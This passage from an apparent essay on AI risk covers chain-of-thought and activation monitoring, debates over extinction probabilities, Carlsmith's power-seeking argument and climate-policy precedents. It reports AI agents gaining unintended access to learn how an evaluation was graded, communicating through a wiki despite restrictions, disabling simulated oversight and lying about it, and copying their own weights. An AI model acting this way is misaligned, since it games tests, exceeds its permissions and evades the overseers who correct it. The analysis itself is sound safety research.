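The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons, and monitorability improved in all three. They do not train the model against a monitor, which could teach it to satisfy the monitor rather than make its reasoning informative. If the method works on frontier models, two models with the same loss and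 architecture could differ considerably in how much their reasoning reveals. The training would not necessarily remove a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps.

According to Barlark, Kaplan suggests a different remedy, which is to use monitors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. Those numbers exist whether or not the model writes out its reasoning, so such a monitor could keep working when the chain of thought is short or uninformative. OpenAI also expects new approaches to monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. If activation monitors replace chain-of-thought monitors, the relation between loss and unwritten reasoning may still hold but matter much less for safety. Companies will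 then need to measure how the accuracy of the new monitors changes with each generation of models.

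## Whether the case for AI risk needs such a parameter

Nobody can yet convert a fall in pretraining loss, or a rise in a capability index, into a probability of catastrophe. Some researchers conclude that governments should ignore such probabilities. Others reply that concern about AI risk never depended on a measured trend, or that not knowing where the danger begins is a reason for caution.

### Probabilities without a method

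The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known sceptical argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object when a government restricts what people may do because of an estimate of extinction risk from AI that it cannot justify to the people the restriction disadvantages. Limiting the open release of models is one example of such a restriction. They don't mind researchers or companies making these estimates.

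One way to justify a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents, and choosing a different set of past drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Extinction caused by AI has no similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think the substitutes people propose, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

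Another way is to calculate the probability from a trusted model of the world, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. With AI, the main unknowns are technology and politics, and no comparable model exists.

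That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, with the middle half ranging from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of superforecasters gave figures very close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds.

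Track records don't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure of telling them apart, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without being detected. But under the first rule, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

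A reader's comment on the essay points out that uncertainty weakens arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can know the direction of the effect if nobody can estimate the risk. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable way to decide who has to make a case first, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

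Their standard is also stricter than the one governments apply to climate change. Estimates of the damage from 3 °C of warming range from 2% to 53%, and governments still use such estimates to price carbon. But the AI estimates are further apart, and the price of carbon is at least based on a warming estimate that few scientists dispute.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for extinction than for narrower questions. They accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, because those forecasts soon turn out right or wrong. The biosecurity forecasters who lowered their estimates after the laboratory trial show that evidence can change minds when part of a question can be tested.

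Their later work is more about what to do in the meantime. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy and treats resilience as the main defence against catastrophe. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call advanced AI transformative but expect slow change in people and organisations to limit its effects more than the technology does. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the leading sceptics, are also founding a research organisation, STABL, to study how capabilities turn into outcomes for society. If it succeeds, it will help to measure the link between capabilities and outcomes that they criticise as missing.

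### Arguments from goals and power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) starts from what a capable agent would have reason to do. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so an AI system that plans well and has a goal its developers didn't intend has a reason to acquire power and to keep people from switching it off. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't act to prevent the clean-up. Carbon dioxide also does nothing to prevent its removal from the air.

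Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more confident. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and don't choose the aims that result. A system far more capable than humanity would pursue those aims with resources that people need to live, and people couldn't stop it. Yudkowsky has often compared this to chess, where a beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict who will win.

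On this view, a coefficient for risk per unit of compute is irrelevant, because the outcome depends on which side is stronger and whether their aims conflict. But the argument doesn't establish when this would happen, and its conclusion still depends on whether training produces aims that conflict badly with ours, whether the advantage is decisive, and whether people fail to correct the problem in time. Developers also have a good deal of influence over the systems they train, whereas a beginner can't change how the grandmaster thinks before the game.

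Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees, whose fate humans now control. Some people take this as a warning about building anything smarter than ourselves. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight", because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, and because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

In *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) objects that people who argue this way can dismiss any historical comparison. When reminded that rulers have controlled unwilling populations for millennia, they answer that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. When reminded of a shortage of computing hardware, they answer that a smart enough system would get around it. No observation of present systems can refute a claim about a future system that differs in whatever way the argument requires. AgentMa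 thinks this is why people who know the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

A commenter replied that history is a poor guide here too. Electricity and telephones didn't automate all mental work, but that is weak evidence about AI, which has a much clearer way of doing so. Both points seem right, and the dispute stays mostly unresolved unless someone can break the argument into parts and test them.

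Some parts of the structural argument have become testable. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Anthropic's audits now measure something close to this, and the o3 experiments on grader preferences bear on which aims training produces. These results make the argument easier to take seriously, but they don't establish its later steps.

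Real incidents don't settle the matter either. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe the Hugging Face hack as the work of hundreds of OpenAI agents trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. AI safety researchers largely saw an alignment crisis, while Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that view and the cybersecurity community's. The agents in the hack gained access nobody had intended them to have, as Carlsmith's argument predicts, but they did so for a test score and caused nothing near a catastrophe.

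### Six premises, multiplied

Carlsmith also gave each of the argument's six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last two columns of the table shift each probability by ten percentage points, with a maximum of 100%.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | All lower | All higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 55% | 75% |
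| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

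Ten points is a small disagreement about questions like these, but it changes the result by a factor of eight. Moving every premise up or down by 20 points gives a range from 0.4% to 26%, a factor of about 70. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate itself varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the central estimate to over 10%.

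Someone who now regards the first two premises as true, because companies already build and sell agents that plan, gets 9.9% from the remaining four. Further capability gains can't raise that figure much through the first two premises. The remaining uncertainty is about how hard alignment is and how well people respond, which a capability index doesn't measure.

The number of premises can also bias the result. People rarely give any premise a probability above 90%, and ten premises at 90% each multiply to only 35%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though someone who already has 5% in mind will tend to arrive at it. Carlsmith also regards 5% as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, since one could happen even if some of the six premises were false.

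In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates objects to using a single number for each step. Suppose there are two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The combined risk is 1% in a quarter of cases, 9% in half and 81% in the remaining quarter. The mean is 25%, but the risk is 9% or less in three cases out of four. Bates's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and Bates thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

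That is a useful correction for anyone who reads 25% as the typical case. But a government that can't tell which case it is in still has to consider the 81%, and the mean includes it. The choice of average matters little for precautions with few downsides, because even a 1.6% risk of losing control of the future is very large. It matters much more for a decision to halt AI development, which would have large downsides.

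### When ignorance counts in favour of caution

In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman published a mathematical version of the precautionary argument, which he called a "dismal theorem". It concerns very high values of climate sensitivity, which are unlikely but would have terrible consequences.

Suppose two scientists agree that climate sensitivity has a 5% chance of being above 5 °C. The first uses a bell curve centred on 3 °C, which puts the chance of more than 10 °C at about 4 in a billion. The second uses a distribution with a fat tail, in which the chance of exceeding a given temperature falls only eightfold when that temperature doubles, so the chance of more than 10 °C is 0.6%. If the loss grows more than eightfold with each doubling, then under the second distribution each doubling adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and the expected loss is infinite.

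Weitzman expected a fat tail because scientists have to estimate the spread of possible sensitivities from limited data, and uncertainty about the spread makes extreme values more likely. He also made the standard economic assumption that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Under these conditions, a cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on what people today should pay to pass on a little more consumption to the future. Weitzman took this mainly as a warning against analyses that leave out the tail.

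William Nordhaus agreed that the shape of the distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Societies don't pay unlimited amounts to remove tiny risks of extinction, such as the risk from asteroids, so people's preferences can't match the assumption about the last dollar. Nordhaus also ran the DICE model with extreme values and got a catastrophe only when he combined high sensitivity, steep damages and a failure to respond. Robert Pindyck of MIT added that the world faces several possible catastrophes and can't give up a large share of its income to prevent each one. Weitzman's own list of other possible catastrophes included runaway computer systems.

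Weitzman's theorem doesn't apply directly to AI, because there is no agreed probability distribution with a tail to examine. A simpler version of the argument does apply. Suppose a minister is 90% confident in experts who put the risk of extinction at zero, and 10% confident in experts who put it at 12%. The minister's overall estimate should be 1.2%. Doubting the pessimists lowers the estimate, but the minister would have to be nearly certain they are wrong for the risk to be negligible.

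Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of infinite loss is enough reason to believe in God. Anyone who treats extinction as an infinite loss has to make preventing it the top priority at any probability above zero. If the loss is finite, the argument is more reasonable, but it then depends on the 12%, which is the kind of number they reject. Precaution against AI could also mean forgoing medical advances, or protection against some other catastrophe, so a cautious person must weigh losses on both sides.

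Nordhaus's point about responding in time probably matters most. If warming is slow, people can see that sensitivity is high and cut emissions further. Developers can also correct course if AI first fails in small, visible ways, and the Hugging Face hack was one such warning. But as Carlsmith points out, a misaligned system might behave well until people could no longer resist it. How much caution makes sense therefore depends on how well overseers can see what models are doing.

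### What governments knew in 1992

Governments agreed to act on climate change without a precise estimate of climate sensitivity. When more than 150 of them signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, the estimated range was still 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Two years earlier, the IPCC had written that scientists probably wouldn't detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for another decade or more. The convention states that "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason" for postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage.

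Governments therefore didn't need a precise estimate to agree, but the agreement was weak. It set no binding limits on emissions, only an aim for rich countries to return to 1990 levels by the end of the decade, and much of what it required was counting and reporting emissions. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has since risen from about 356 ppm to 425 ppm. Researchers narrowed the range for sensitivity in 2020, but emissions didn't fall as a result. A more precise estimate helps governments choose a target but does little to reduce the cost of meeting it.

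The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was much more effective. It required cuts in the production of CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, although scientists had not yet settled whether the gases caused the hole over Antarctica. Chemical companies could develop substitutes at a tolerable price, and that probably mattered more than the state of the science.

In both cases, though, governments could base their decisions on a known mechanism. Laboratory measurements had shown that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and chemists had worked out in 1974 how CFCs could destroy ozone. Even at the low end of the climate range, 1.5 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide, continued burning of coal and oil would warm the planet, so scientists mostly argued about how much and how soon.

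AI has part of this. The mechanism for misuse is simple, since a person who gets good help is more likely to succeed, but the best laboratory trial in biology did not establish whether the help was good enough to matter. The mechanism for misalignment is only partly established. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes laboratory experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In one study, a model copied what appeared to be its own code and weights to new servers. The behaviour was usually crude or easy to detect, and a real loss of control would require several such abilities to work together for a long time.

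AI risk has no bounded range. Some competent people put the risk of catastrophe near zero, others put it above 10%, and the evidence does not rule out either estimate. The 1992 precedent is therefore good support for measures as modest as the convention's. California's SB 53, which makes developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, is about as demanding. The precedent is weaker support for stopping AI development, which would be a much larger step than governments took in 1992 and would rest on less evidence.

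### When the response changes the slope

Developers react to measurements of their models, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. This would be a problem for an AI parameter even with better data, and climate sensitivity has no equivalent problem.

Suppose that, without safeguards, the first generation of models would cause 100 units of harm, the second 200 and the third 400. Developers notice the growing danger and block 50% of the harm, then 75%, then 87.5%, so actual harm is 50 units each time. An analyst who plotted actual harm against capability would find a slope of zero and might conclude that capability is safe. But if the safeguards failed in the third generation, harm would jump to 400 units.

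Governments respond to climate estimates too, but cutting emissions changes the amount of carbon dioxide without changing climate sensitivity. Scientists can also describe a world without climate policy and compare other futures with it. A second reader, commenting on the 2024 essay, argues that AI has no such baseline because customers want systems that do what they ask, so companies work on control as part of making a product. A forecast for AI "without safety work" therefore describes a scenario that is unlikely to occur.

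A lack of serious incidents so far doesn't show that the danger is small, because safeguards may have prevented them. An alarming forecast may also be too high if it ignores how people would react to it. Carlsmith allows for such reactions in his fourth premise, since part of the 35% chance that it is false comes from his expectation that smaller failures would prompt a response.

AI models also change design from one generation to the next. The move to reasoning models and GPT-6 Astra's apparent change of architecture both broke relations that had held for earlier models. By contrast, evidence from 20,000 years ago still helps to narrow the range for climate sensitivity, because the planet that warmed after the last ice age is the same one that is warming now.

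Sceptics can fairly say that this leaves no stable set of cases to count. People who argue from goals and power can say it is a reason to rely on features that would remain if systems were redesigned, but those features may not remain either. Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that there won't be strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand power, perhaps because collections of specialised tools would do most tasks.

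### Deciding before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues call the central difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to their report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel.

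Loss of control has been described as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity. Some experts think it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will use them. The evidence is already robust for risks from AI-generated media and cybersecurity, but it is much weaker for risks from future capabilities, where it comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

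Bengio and colleagues also point out that computer scientists can't yet give the numerical assurances about AI that other safety-critical industries often have to give. They recommend no particular policy, but they describe what companies and governments can do without such assurances. Developers can use several layers of safeguards in case one fails, and governments can strengthen critical infrastructure and prepare to recover from incidents. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also want resilience to be central, so people who disagree completely about the probability of extinction can support some of the same measures.

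Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying at the report's launch that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year". The report judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but it covers evidence published before December 2025, which predates the Hugging Face hack and the newest models. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were publishing an update between the first two editions.
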